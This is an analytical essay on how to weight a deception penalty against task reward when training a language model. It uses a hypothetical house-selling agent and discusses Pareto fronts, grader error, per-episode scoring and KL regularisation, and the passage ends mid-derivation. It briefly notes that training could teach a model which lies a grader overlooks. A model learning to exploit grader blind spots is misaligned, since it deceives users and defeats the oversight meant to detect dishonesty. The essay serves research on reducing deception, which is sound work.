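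So far the penalty has fallen on deception itself. In practice it falls on whatever the grader marks as deception. Suppose the grader gives a yes-or-no flag. It flags a deceptive episode with probability q, the true-positive rate, and an honest one with probability f, the false-positive rate. On average H then scores 0.50 − λf and L scores 1.00 − λq. They tie at

λ* = 0.50 / (q − f)

With q = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the switching weight is 0.667, a third higher than with a perfect grader. If the grader catches only 30% of fabrications, the switching weight rises to 2. If the grader flags honest and deceptive episodes equally often, no penalty makes H the better policy. The formula treats q as fixed, but training may teach the model which lies the grader overlooks, which would lower q and raise the required λ.

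False positives make a very large λ risky. Suppose another honest seller openly declines to answer questions about the house. Only 45% of buyers come, but the grader never flags this seller because there are no answers to flag. With f = 0.05, declining to answer scores higher than answering honestly once λ is above 1, so H is the best policy only when λ is between 0.667 and 1. If the grader caught only half of the fabrications, H would need a λ above 1.11 to beat L and below 1 to beat the silent seller, so H would not be the best policy at any λ.

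### The same penalty for small and large lies

A yes-or-no flag can also remove a compromise that a graded score would allow. B exaggerates in every episode, so a perfect flag marks all of its episodes, as it does L's. Both policies receive the full penalty λ, but L earns 0.20 more task reward, so B is never the best policy. With graded marks, B was the best for λ between 1/3 and 3/4. With the flag, the seller again switches directly from fabrication to honesty at λ = 0.5. A developer who used a deception rate as the training penalty would get this result.

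Economists have the same concern about criminal penalties and call it marginal deterrence, which George Stigler discussed in 1970. Punishment has to increase with the seriousness of the offence so that someone who has already decided to commit a small offence still has a reason not to commit a larger one. If the penalty is the same for exaggerating about the neighbourhood and inventing a garage, a seller who will be penalized anyway might as well invent the garage.

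Neufeld notes a related problem with fixed punishments for breaking rules. Some rules apply only after the agent has broken another one, and specify how to limit the damage. In Neufeld's system, an agent that follows such a rule can receive the same punishment as one that ignores it. Neufeld suggests penalties could depend on how much of the rule system an action violates, but doesn't test this.

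A grader that often misses mild exaggerations produces a graded penalty by accident. If it flags 80% of L's episodes and 5% of H's, B is the best policy for some values of λ as long as the grader flags fewer than half of B's episodes. If it flags 40% of them, B is best for λ between 0.5 and 0.857.

Graded marks are not always preferable, because the flag makes complete honesty the best policy at a lower λ. With B available and a perfect grader, H becomes the best policy at λ = 0.5 under the flag and at λ = 0.75 under graded marks. Graded marks give B at both λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6, while the flag gives L at 0.4 and H at 0.6. A developer who is confident that λ is high enough would do better with the flag, but if λ is too low, the flag would produce fabrication where graded marks would produce exaggeration.

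## Randomised policies and the convex frontier

So far the seller has had to use one policy in every conversation. The developer could instead assign a random 40% of conversations to L and the rest to H. On average, 70% of buyers would then come to the showing, compared with 60% under E, at the same deception score of 0.40. The mixture dominates E, so E is no longer on the Pareto front of averages. A developer who judges policies by those averages therefore loses nothing if maximising a weighted sum never yields E.

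Randomising has the same effect in the standard test problems. In Deep Sea Treasure, no weight selects the treasure that is worth 24 and takes 13 moves to reach. A submarine that goes to the furthest treasure two-thirds of the time and the nearest one otherwise also takes 13 moves on average, but brings back an average of 83. In the spaceship problem, suppose the ship always takes the detour home, and on the way out takes the detour a third of the time and the teleporter otherwise. It succeeds on 90% of trips, as often as the plan that no weight selects, and takes 13 units of time on average instead of 14.5.

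### The theorem

Tossing a coin before each conversation requires the seller to stick to the result until the end. Reinforcement learning usually looks for a simpler, stationary policy, which gives fixed probabilities for the actions in each state and uses no memory beyond that state. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that stationary policies are enough when a problem has finitely many states and actions and rewards are discounted by a fixed factor γ per step. Under these conditions, the average outcomes that stationary randomised policies can attain form a convex set.

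The supporting hyperplane theorem then applies, so every Pareto-optimal outcome maximises a weighted sum for some non-negative weights that are not all zero. With two objectives and finitely many states and actions, a finite λ always suffices, because the front consists of finitely many straight edges, none of them vertical.

Parts of this were already known. Lu, Herman and Yu credit Feinberg and Shwartz with a 1995 proof for policies that may change over time, and Vamplew's group with similar results for mixtures of deterministic policies. Lu, Herman and Yu write that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set was irregular for stationary policies, and that this belief was the main reason for thinking weighted sums could not find every good policy.

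The main proof uses small changes to a policy in several states at once. If no weights, positive or negative, make a policy the best, then some such change can move its average outcome in any given direction, including towards more reward and less deception. No weights would make a policy in a dent of the front the best, so it could be improved in this way. But a policy on the front can't be improved in both respects at once, so the front can't have a dent.

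### Counting how often each action occurs

An older route to the same result uses occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy lists how often each action occurs in each state, with later steps counting for less:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t)

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. Write r(s, a) for the task reward of an action and d(s, a) for its deception mark. Then

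R = Σ x(s, a)·r(s, a) / (1 − γ) and D = Σ x(s, a)·d(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Both are linear in x, so averaging two occupancy measures also averages their R and their D. (D is here a discounted total of the marks for single steps.)

What remains is to find a stationary policy that has the averaged measure. A list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when the visits balance, that is, when the share of time in each state equals the share that starts there plus the share that arrives from elsewhere:

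Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)·μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′)·x(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the chance of starting in s, P(s | s′, a′) is the chance that action a′ in state s′ leads to s, and the last sum runs over all s′ and a′. The condition is linear, so any weighted average of two lists that satisfy it also satisfies it. The policy recovered from a list chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for s. Lu, Herman and Yu attribute the convexity of this set to Kallenberg (1983) and use it to give a second proof of their own theorem.

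Suppose a buyer asks two questions, and the developer wants the averages of 60% H and 40% L. If the state is the conversation so far, the recipe gives a seller that lies on the first question with probability 0.4 and repeats that choice on the second. This matches the coin toss exactly. If the state is only the number of the question, the recipe gives a seller that lies on each question independently with probability 0.4. Then 16% of conversations contain two lies, 48% one and 36% none, whereas the coin toss gives 40% with two and 60% with none. R and D are still the same, provided the reward and the mark for each answer don't depend on the other answer.

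For a language model, the state is the text so far, so the first version applies. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length make the number of states finite, though enormous. Discounting is unnecessary because every conversation ends.

### An example with two states

Lu, Herman and Yu illustrate the theorem with a problem that has two states and two actions, x and y. Each action earns a pair of rewards, one for each objective:

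| | Action x | Action y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 | (1, 5) | (5, 1) |
| State 2 | (10, 1) | (5, 2) |

Whatever the agent does, it has an even chance of being in either state at the next step, and γ is 0.5. Starting from state 1, the first step counts fully, and all later steps together count as much as one more step, split evenly between the states. The total is therefore 1.5 times the reward in state 1 plus 0.5 times the reward in state 2. The four deterministic policies come out as follows, with w as the weight on the first objective and 1 − w as the weight on the second:

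| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | First objective | Second objective | Best for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | y | 4 | 8.5 | w below 1/6 |
| x | x | 6.5 | 8 | w between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| y | y | 10 | 2.5 | no w |
| y | x | 12.5 | 2 | w above 1/2 |

None of the four policies dominates another, and the one that always chooses y is in the same position as E. But an agent that chooses x 40% of the time in state 1 and always in state 2 gets 10.1 and 4.4, which is better than always choosing y on both objectives. The true front consists of two straight edges joining the other three policies, and the always-y policy lies well inside it.

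### Why the jump remains

In a finite problem with two objectives, the attainable outcomes form a polygon, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A linear weighting selects a single corner unless its lines of equal score are parallel to an edge. In the two-state example, every positive weighting except w = 1/6 and w = 1/2 therefore selects a corner, even though almost all points on the front lie between corners and require a randomised policy.

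For the house seller, let p be the share of conversations that L handles. The weighted sum is

0.50 + (0.5 − λ)p

This is highest at p = 1 when λ is below 0.5 and at p = 0 when λ is above 0.5. At λ = 0.5, p drops out and every mixture scores 0.50. The mixture with a deception score of 0.40 is therefore optimal for some weight, as the theorem implies, but H, L and all the other mixtures are optimal for that same weight. As λ rises past 0.5, the selected policy still switches from fabrication in every conversation to complete honesty in one step.

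Lu, Herman and Yu conclude that weighted sums are not the bottleneck in principle, but give two reasons why algorithms that use them still find few of the policies on the front. The first is that most reinforcement-learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, because a single objective always has an optimal deterministic policy. The second is numerical. A developer doesn't know the exact switching weight, and even a tiny error in it leads to a corner. With the right weight, all points on the edge have the same weighted sum, so the algorithm returns an arbitrary one. During training, errors in the estimated rewards have much the same effect as changes in the weight, so the policy that maximises the estimated weighted sum can keep switching from corner to corner.

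This matters to a developer whose preferences are not linear. If R and D are averages over all conversations, the developer who valued policies at R − 0.55D² would value the mixture at 0.612 and E, the best of the three fixed policies, at 0.512. That developer should prefer the mixture, but training at a fixed λ can't be relied on to produce it.

The developer can avoid needing an exact weight by training once at λ = 0.4 and once at λ = 0.6, which gives L and H, and then randomly dividing conversations between the two models in any proportion. Finding all the corners takes more work. *SURF* (2026), which studies how to choose weights that cover the front evenly, describes a standard method called Optimistic Linear Support. This method uses the policies found so far to pick each new weight. After H and L, the next weight to try is 0.5, where they tie. If the better compromise B is available,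 it scores 0.60 at that weight against 0.50 for the other two, and the search has found a new corner. If nothing beats 0.50, there are no more corners between H and L.

### A bonus for random choices

Lu, Herman and Yu propose to remove the corners by rewarding the agent for choosing actions at random. At each step they add αf(π) to every reward, where π is the policy's probabilities for the actions in the current state, α sets the size of the bonus, and f is strongly concave. Strong concavity means that the average of two different sets of probabilities has a higher f than the average of their f values, by a margin that grows with the difference between the sets. They use entropy for f, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The negative sum of squared probabilities has a similar effect, but entropy is easier to estimate from samples.

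With the bonus, two different policies can no longer tie for best, because a policy that averages their choices in a state where they differ would score higher than both. They prove that each positive weighting then has exactly one best outcome, that this outcome changes continuously with the weights, and that every point on the new front is the best outcome for some positive weighting.

In the two-state example one can work out the effect directly. The probability of choosing y in state 1 is 1 / (1 + exp((4 − 8w)/α)):

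| w | No bonus | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | anything | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The bonus also makes the agent randomise in states where randomising doesn't help. At w = 0.45 and α = 0.5, the agent chooses y in state 2 about 3% of the time, although x is clearly better there. The new front also includes the bonus in its rewards, so it only approximates the original front, and the approximation gets worse as α increases.

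Lu, Herman and Yu trained networks on this example. Without a bonus, the estimates fluctuated around the corners and moved smoothly between two of them where the true answer jumps. With α = 0.1 most of the fluctuation disappeared, and with α = 0.5 the estimate was nearly perfect.

They also tested their algorithm, CAPQL, on four simulated robots whose objectives include moving forward and using little force. Over five training runs per robot, it had a higher average weighted reward than three other methods based on weighted sums. On the one-legged Hopper, a stronger bonus made learning faster and steadier, but final performance dropped at α = 0.8, the largest value they tried. These tests provide less evidence about the front than the two-state example does, because they measure the weighted reward, at weights fairly close to equal, and not how much of the front the policies cover. Entropy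 bonuses also help agents explore, which could explain part of the gain.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* calls this work the strongest theoretical defence of weighted sums and points out that the objective is still linear even with the bonus.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem covers only finite problems, but researchers have also relied on it for others. In *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) train one network that produces a robot controller for any weighting. They give the usual warning that a weighted sum finds only part of the Pareto set, then cite the theorem to justify using one. But their robots have continuous states and actions, and the controllers come from a ten-dimensional slice of a much larger space of network parameters. The theorem doesn't establish convexity in this setting,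 though it may well hold approximately.

As the slice suggests, every stationary policy must also be available. The proof builds a new policy out of two old ones, and a network with limited capacity or shared parameters may not be able to represent it. Randomly assigning each conversation to one of two trained models avoids this problem because the random choice is made outside both networks.

R and D must also be averages over episodes, and a developer may care about each conversation instead.

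Both averages must also refer to the same environment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers the case where they don't, giving each objective its own model of how actions change the state. It proves a sufficient condition for stationary policies to reach the whole Pareto front, so one can't assume that they always do. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between policies would still give every weighted average, but a stationary policy may not be able to match the coin toss in several environments at once. A language model that reads the whole conversation avoids this problem because its next answer can depend on its earlier ones.

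Finally, the theorem assumes that a policy is evaluated from one starting state, or from a fixed mix of starting states. In the two-state example, an agent that always chooses between x and y with equal probability gets 8.25 and 5.25 from state 1, and other policies get more of both. But Lu, Herman and Yu show that no policy improves on this one in both objectives from both starting states at once. So if a developer requires that no type of buyer end up worse off, some policies are again undominated even though no weighting of the two objectives selects them.

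### Weighted sums in linear-quadratic control

These conditions are sufficient for weighted sums to work, but not all of them are necessary. *Multi-Objective LQR with Linear Scalarization* (Jadbabaie, Shah and Sinclair, 2024) studies the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control engineering problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control signal, and the costs are quadratic in both. In one example, one objective is to keep an inverted pendulum upright and the other is to limit its acceleration. States and actions are continuous, there is no discounting, and the controller deterministically multiplies the state by a matrix K.

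The set of matrices K that keep the system stable is not convex, so the usual theorem about convex problems doesn't apply. Jadbabaie and colleagues instead describe a controller with different variables, including a matrix P, which records how large the states become over time, and the product KP. The costs and constraints are convex in these variables, and one can translate any solution back into a controller without raising its costs. A Pareto-optimal controller therefore corresponds to a Pareto-optimal point of a convex problem. That point minimises a weighted sum of the costs for some choice of weights, and the controller minimises the same weighted sum.

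The jump also disappears in this problem. Each weighting has a single best controller, and changing the weights by a small amount ε changes each cost by at most a constant times ε. A developer who tunes the weights would therefore see the costs change gradually, and a fine grid of weights would approximate the entire front well.

### The usual claim, step by step

The familiar argument says that weighted sums can't select outcomes on non-convex stretches of the front, that real fronts have such stretches, and that some of the best compromises are therefore out of reach. Its soundness depends on the policies that the developer allows, assuming a finite problem and objectives that are averages:

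| Statement | Policies without chance | All randomised policies | Randomised policies that a limited network can represent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A weighted sum never selects an outcome below the line joining two other attainable outcomes | true | true | true |
| The Pareto front can contain such outcomes | true | false | true |
| Some Pareto-optimal policies can fail to be best at any λ | true | false | true |
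| The selected policy can jump past compromises as λ changes | true | true | true |

Recent work on language models often omits the condition. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that fixed weights "provably" fail on non-convex parts of the front. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, cite that paper and repeat the claim for agents that use tools. But they define a policy as stochastic and its objectives as expected returns, and in that setting the claim fails if every policy is available. They also prove that the first stage of their method eventually covers all supported points, which are all the Pareto-optimal points when every randomised policy is allowed.

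Lu, Wang and colleagues also argue that the map from a network's parameters to its objectives is highly non-linear and non-convex. This alone doesn't make the front non-convex. Suppose a seller has a single parameter θ and lies in a share 1/(1 + e^−θ) of conversations. R and D are non-linear functions of θ, but all the outcomes lie on the straight line between H and L. In linear-quadratic control, the parameters themselves form a non-convex set, and weighted sums still find every point on the front. A non-convex map can make training get stuck, but that is a different problem.

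Their results fit that second explanation better. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for accuracy, brevity and clarity, and adjusted the reward during training according to whether the front was advancing. In one comparison, average accuracy rose from 0.789 to 0.805 and clarity from 0.977 to 0.988, while answers became slightly shorter. If individual policies improved on all three rewards, the fixed-weight runs had not found the best policies for their weights, because a policy that maximises a sum with positive weights can't be dominated. Better training at the same weights might have closed the gap, whatever the shape of the front.

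## Average honesty and honesty in each episode

Suppose 1,000 buyers talk to the house seller. The mixture of 60% H and 40% L brings 700 of them to the showing, and E brings 600. Both have an average deception score of 0.40, so a developer who looks only at averages should prefer the mixture. But the mixture gives 400 buyers fabricated details, and they will arrive to find a house very different from the one they heard about, while E misleads no buyer that badly.

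### Two ways to score a policy

Let r and d be the task reward and the deception mark of a single episode, and let u(r, d) be the utility of that outcome. A developer can average the outcomes and then score the result:

utility of the average = u(E[r], E[d]) = u(R, D)

Or the developer can score each episode and then average the scores:

average of the utility = E[u(r, d)]

Researchers call the utility of the average "scalarised expected returns" (SER) and the average of the utility "expected scalarised returns" (ESR). For a weighted sum the two are equal, because E[r − λd] = R − λD. For other utilities they can differ, and *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) points out that two users with the same nonlinear utility may want different policies if one optimises SER and the other ESR.

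Take the rule that no episode may have a deception mark above 0.5. As a utility, let an episode count for r if its mark is at most 0.5 and for nothing otherwise:

| Policy | R | D | Utility of the average | Average of the utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 60% H, 40% L | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| L | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

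When the developer scores the average over episodes, the mixture has the highest utility because its D of 0.40 is within the limit, even though 40% of its episodes break the rule. If the developer scores each episode separately, those 40% contribute 0 and the honest ones contribute 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30. The mixture is then worse than H, and E is the best policy.

Randomising between policies never raises average utility above what the better policy gets alone, because the mixture's score is the weighted average of their scores. So the argument that randomising makes E unnecessary doesn't apply to a developer who scores each episode.

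For example, the developer who valued policies at R − 0.55D² applied the formula to averages, which gave the mixture 0.612 and E 0.512. But the developer squared D because customers forgive exaggeration and sue over fabrications, and a customer sues over one conversation rather than the seller's average. The developer should therefore score each episode at r − 0.55d². E still gets 0.512, but the mixture falls to 0.48, below even H at 0.50.

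Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the two criteria rank a pair of actions in opposite orders. The first action leads to rewards of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and the second always leads to (1, 1). The utility is the product of the two rewards. The first action's average rewards are (1.5, 1.5), which give a utility of 2.25, compared with 1 for the second. But the first action has a utility of 0 in every episode, while the second has a utility of 1.

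### Whether deception adds up across episodes

Roijers and colleagues suggest using the utility of the average when a policy will run many times and its returns accumulate, as when the same person uses it each time. If it will run only a few times, or each episode serves a different person, they recommend the average of the utility. A patient who gets one course of treatment doesn't benefit from its working well on average for others. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* similarly recommends scoring each episode when the task is cancer detection and scoring the average when it is repeated investment.

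The average is the right target for some house sellers. If the property company pays compensation in proportion to deception, E and the mixture cost it the same in total compensation, but the mixture brings 100 more visits per 1,000 buyers, so the company should choose the mixture.

The case against averaging is that an honest answer to one buyer does not help another who was deceived. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) make this argument about ethical harms in general in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. They accept averages for resources such as a power or bandwidth budget, where using less at one time makes up for using more at another. Most house buyers have one conversation with the seller, so Roijers and colleagues' rule also favours scoring each episode.

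However, whether scoring each episode favours E depends on how fast the harm to a buyer grows with the deception mark. If harm is proportional to the mark, the mixture does the same total harm as E and gets more visits. If all deceptions are about equally bad, because the breach of trust is what matters, the mixture is much better, since it deceives 400 people instead of 1,000. E causes less harm only if a fabrication is more than 2.5 times as bad for a buyer as a mild exaggeration, and even then E is better overall only if the reduction in harm outweighs the lost visits.

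A fairness argument also favours E over the mixture. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) builds on the Pigou-Dalton principle from welfare economics, which favours transfers from better-off people to worse-off people. If being less deceived counts as being better off, such transfers turn the mixture into E, because the 400 buyers who heard fabrications are deceived less, the other 600 are deceived more, and the total stays the same. A defender of the mixture can reply that it treats buyers equally before the coin toss, since each has the same 40% chance of hearing fabrications. But a buyer who cared only about avoiding harm would prefer that gamble to the certainty of hearing exaggerations only if fabrication were less than 2.5 times as bad, so the strength of the reply depends on how harm grows with the degree of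 deception.

Scoring each episode still lets higher reward in some episodes make up for violations in others. Under the rule above, a seller that broke the limit in 1% of conversations and earned 0.62 in the rest would score 0.614 and beat E. A developer who wants no violations needs a hard limit on every episode.

### What a single reward can express

No weighted sum of average task reward and average deception ranks E above the mixture, because the mixture earns 0.10 more task reward at the same D. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study more generally what can be achieved with a single Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action.

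They treat a goal as a ranking of all policies. Their first theorem covers goals that combine several average rewards, such as R and D. A single Markovian reward can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking.

This is because R, D and the average of any Markovian reward are all linear functions of the occupancy measure. If the ranking depends only on R and D, the new reward must have the same average for any two policies with equal R and equal D. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of R and D, plus a constant. The proof also requires the policies' occupancy measures to cover enough of the space, which Skalse and Abate show they do. The result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a group's utility as a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

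For example, the theorem rules out a single reward for "maximise task reward but keep average deception below a limit", except in trivial cases such as when every policy meets the limit.

Reproducing a whole ranking of policies is a strict requirement. Skalse and Abate also show that, for any deterministic stationary policy, a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others makes it optimal. But a developer who could write down that reward would already know the policy. Skalse and Abate prefer rankings because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex problem, so the reward should also order the imperfect ones correctly. Even if a reward only has to make the desired policy optimal, no Markovian reward makes a randomised policy the only optimal one. A developer who wants exactly 40% L therefore can't single out that mixture with such a reward. At λ = 0.5, for example, every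 mixture tied.

Their second theorem compares two rewards' totals over single episodes. If the totals rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one total equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Under these conditions, a developer can't make one total a logarithm or any other curved function of the other.

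Tree-shaped problems are an exception, because only one path leads to each state and the state therefore shows everything that has happened. Skalse and Abate set this case aside because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would no longer work as intended in a different environment. The exception is more useful for language models. If the state is the full text so far, the problem is tree-shaped, and a grader that reads the finished conversation can score it however the developer likes.

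The developer who scores episodes at r − 0.55d² can therefore have the grader square its marks. The average squared mark is 0 for H, 0.16 for E, 0.40 for the mixture and 1 for L. With squared marks, E is the best policy for every penalty weight between 0.476 and 0.625. The objective is still a weighted sum, but it now uses the average of d² instead of D², and that average can't be calculated from the original D.

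### The Craftax experiment

Few experiments compare training on averages with training on single episodes. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* reports that most published algorithms optimise either a weighted sum or the utility of the average. One technical reason, according to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), is that many algorithms need a utility that adds up step by step, which rules out a nonlinear utility of an episode.

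Singh and colleagues made the comparison in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and encounters creatures. In their main task, killing a harmless creature such as a cow is a violation. Cows are easy food, but the agent can also grow plants to eat. An agent trained only on the game's score averaged 37.1 points and killed at least one harmless creature in 95% of episodes.

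They trained agents in four ways, with three runs at each setting:

- **Penalties with termination.** Each violation costs 10 points. Depending on the version, the episode ends at the first violation, at the fourth, or not at all.
- **Weighted sum.** The penalty gets one of five weights between 0.1 and 10.
- **Adaptive constraint.** The penalty weight rises while the average number of violations per episode is above a limit and falls while it is below. The limits range from 0.5 to 4.
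- **Per-episode budget.** The game score counts almost fully while the episode stays within a budget of k violations, and hardly at all once it exceeds the budget.

With g for the game score and v for the number of violations in the episode, the budget utility is

u = σ(12(k + 0.5 − v))·g − v

where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. For k = 1, the factor in front of g is 0.998 after one violation and 0.002 after two. The last term charges one point per violation, less than the roughly 2.5 points that a kill is worth, so the agent has a reason to use its budget.

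To train on this utility, Singh and colleagues showed the agent its running totals of score and penalties. At each step, its reward was the change in u since the previous step. Without discounting, these changes add up to the utility of the whole episode. They used a discount factor of 0.99, so the total only approximates that utility, and they found that the choice of discount factor could shift the score by about 3 points.

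On a plot of average score against average violations, all four methods traced the same front. Reducing violations almost to zero cost each of them between 5 and 6 points. The differences appeared when Singh and colleagues matched agents from three of the methods by score and counted violations in about 2,400 episodes for each:

| Training | Average score | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
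| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-episode budget, k = 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Adaptive constraint, limit 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted sum looks far worse partly because of how the agents were matched. Its agent also had more violations on average, 3.0 per 1,000 steps, compared with 1.7 for the budget and 1.6 for the constraint. Singh and colleagues consider the comparison generous to the weighted sum because its agent scored higher. But on a shared front, a higher score comes with more violations, which makes bad episodes more likely. Another weighted-sum agent, with a score of 32.9, averaged only 1.18 violations in its worst tenth of episodes.

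The budget and constraint agents had nearly equal averages, so they make a cleaner comparison. The budget agent did slightly better. The constraint agent only had to keep its average to 0.5, not limit each episode to one violation, so its extra violations don't show that it failed at its task.

Singh and colleagues also checked whether the budget agent did better only because it had access to its running totals. They gave the same information to a weighted-sum agent. Its worst tenth averaged 1.12 violations at a score of 32.5, compared with 1.18 at 32.9 for the ordinary weighted-sum agent. The extra information alone seems to make little difference.

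In a second task, harvesting more than eight units of wood was a violation. At a score of about 34.5, the budget agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes and the constraint agent averaged 3.73, a much larger gap. But one run collapsed, and a single weighted-sum setting did best on the averages. A third task, about killing distant enemies, wasn't useful for comparing the methods because even the unconstrained agent almost never broke the rule.

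These results all come from one game, with three runs per setting, and they measure harm to game creatures rather than deception. A program counted the violations almost perfectly, but a grader of deception would make more mistakes.

### What a limit on every episode costs

The budget agent lay on the same front as the others, so the limit on each episode did not worsen its average tradeoff between reward and honesty. In other problems, such a limit can reduce reward. If the house seller's average deception must stay at or below 0.5, an even mixture of H and L earns 0.75, but if every episode must meet that limit, the best policy is E, which earns 0.60.

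Craftax was an easy case because most of the reward to be gained from violations came from the first one. Raising the budget from one violation to two and then four didn't increase the score, which went from 34.2 to 34.0 and 33.2, but violations in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10. The house seller is the opposite case because mild exaggeration earns little and fabrication earns a lot.

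A robot can stay within a safety limit on average and still far exceed it in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, study simulated robots that incur a cost for unsafe behaviour, such as entering a hazard or moving too fast, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. A robot that incurs no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in ten others averages 10, well within the limit, but averages 100 over its worst tenth of episodes. *SteinGate* (2026) also describes how many safe runs can offset a few catastrophic ones when the limit applies to the average.

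Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on navigation tasks, and the worst tenth of episodes had a cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In one task, an algorithm had an average cost of 19 but a cost of 139 in the worst tenth of episodes. Stronger penalties, including some aimed at the worst episodes, pushed the task reward towards zero before the worst tenth came within the limit. In walking and running tasks, however, several methods kept the worst tenth within the limit and earned a high reward.

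They suggest that this works where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded. But some method kept the worst tenth within the limit in every walking or running task, and none did in any navigation task, so something else about the two kinds of task could explain the difference. For a house seller, the equivalent condition is that some policy attracts plenty of buyers while being honest or exaggerating only mildly.

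### Reporting more than the average

Another seller that exaggerates as mildly as E but brings in 70% of buyers would have the same average task reward and average deception as the mixture of H and L. A plot of these two averages would not show that the mixture fabricates for 40% of buyers.

Unlike the average mark, the deception rate distinguishes these two, because it is 100% for the exaggerating seller and 40% for the mixture. But it can't distinguish a seller that exaggerates to 40% of buyers from one that fabricates claims for 40%. The main results of Zhang and colleagues are deception rates, so they measure how often each model deceived but not how badly.

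*LH-Deception* (2025), a study of deception in long interactions, reports three figures for each model: the deception rate, the average severity over all interactions, and the average severity over the deceptive ones. For the house seller, these figures and the worst tenth are:

| | Deception rate | Average mark | Average mark of deceptive episodes | Average mark of the worst tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
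| Mild exaggeration to everyone | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% H, 40% L | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A policy that mixes mild and severe lies can have the same average severity as one that always lies moderately, but a histogram of the marks would distinguish them.

Averaging can hide serious deception within an episode too. One of Abdulhai and colleagues' measures is a rating of each response from 1 (not deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). A conversation with one response rated 5 and nine rated 1 averages 1.4, as does a conversation with four responses rated 2 and six rated 1. A developer who cares about serious lies could score the episode by its worst response.

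Measuring the worst episodes also takes a more accurate grader than measuring the average does. If a yes-or-no grader wrongly flags 5% of honest episodes, a completely honest seller averages 0.05 overall but 0.5 in the worst tenth, where all the false flags fall. Once the grader flags at least 10% of episodes, the worst tenth always averages 1, however severe the dishonesty is. Even if the grader scores severity on a scale, the worst tenth of a 100-conversation test is only ten conversations, so someone should read them before relying on the figure.

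## How regularisation, varied prompts and shared parameters change the jump

The calculation that put the switch from L to H at λ = 0.5 assumed that training maximises exactly R − λD alone, and that lying brings in the same number of extra buyers in every conversation. Neither assumption fits language models well. Developers often add a term that penalises changing the model too much, and lying raises reward far more on some prompts than on others. Both make the average deception score fall more gradually as λ rises. But the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts, so a model may be unable to lie on some and stay honest on others, which can bring the jump back.

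### A charge for leaving the reference model

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that already writes well, and chasing a score can ruin its writing. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a fixed earlier model, called the reference model. The charge is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained policy gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when the trained policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives.

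Write s(y) = r(y) − λd(y) for the score of an answer. Training now maximises the average of s(y) minus β·KL, and the probabilities have to add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier c for that constraint, setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

s(y) − β·(log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + c = 0

Solving for π(y) and collecting the constants, one gets

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((r(y) − λd(y)) / β)

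The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. This formula is standard, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of it.

For the house seller, let p₀ be the share of conversations in which the reference model behaves like L, and suppose it behaves like H in the rest. Let p be the same share after training. The constant of proportionality cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use to compare any two answers. This leaves

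log(p / (1 − p)) = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + (0.5 − λ) / β

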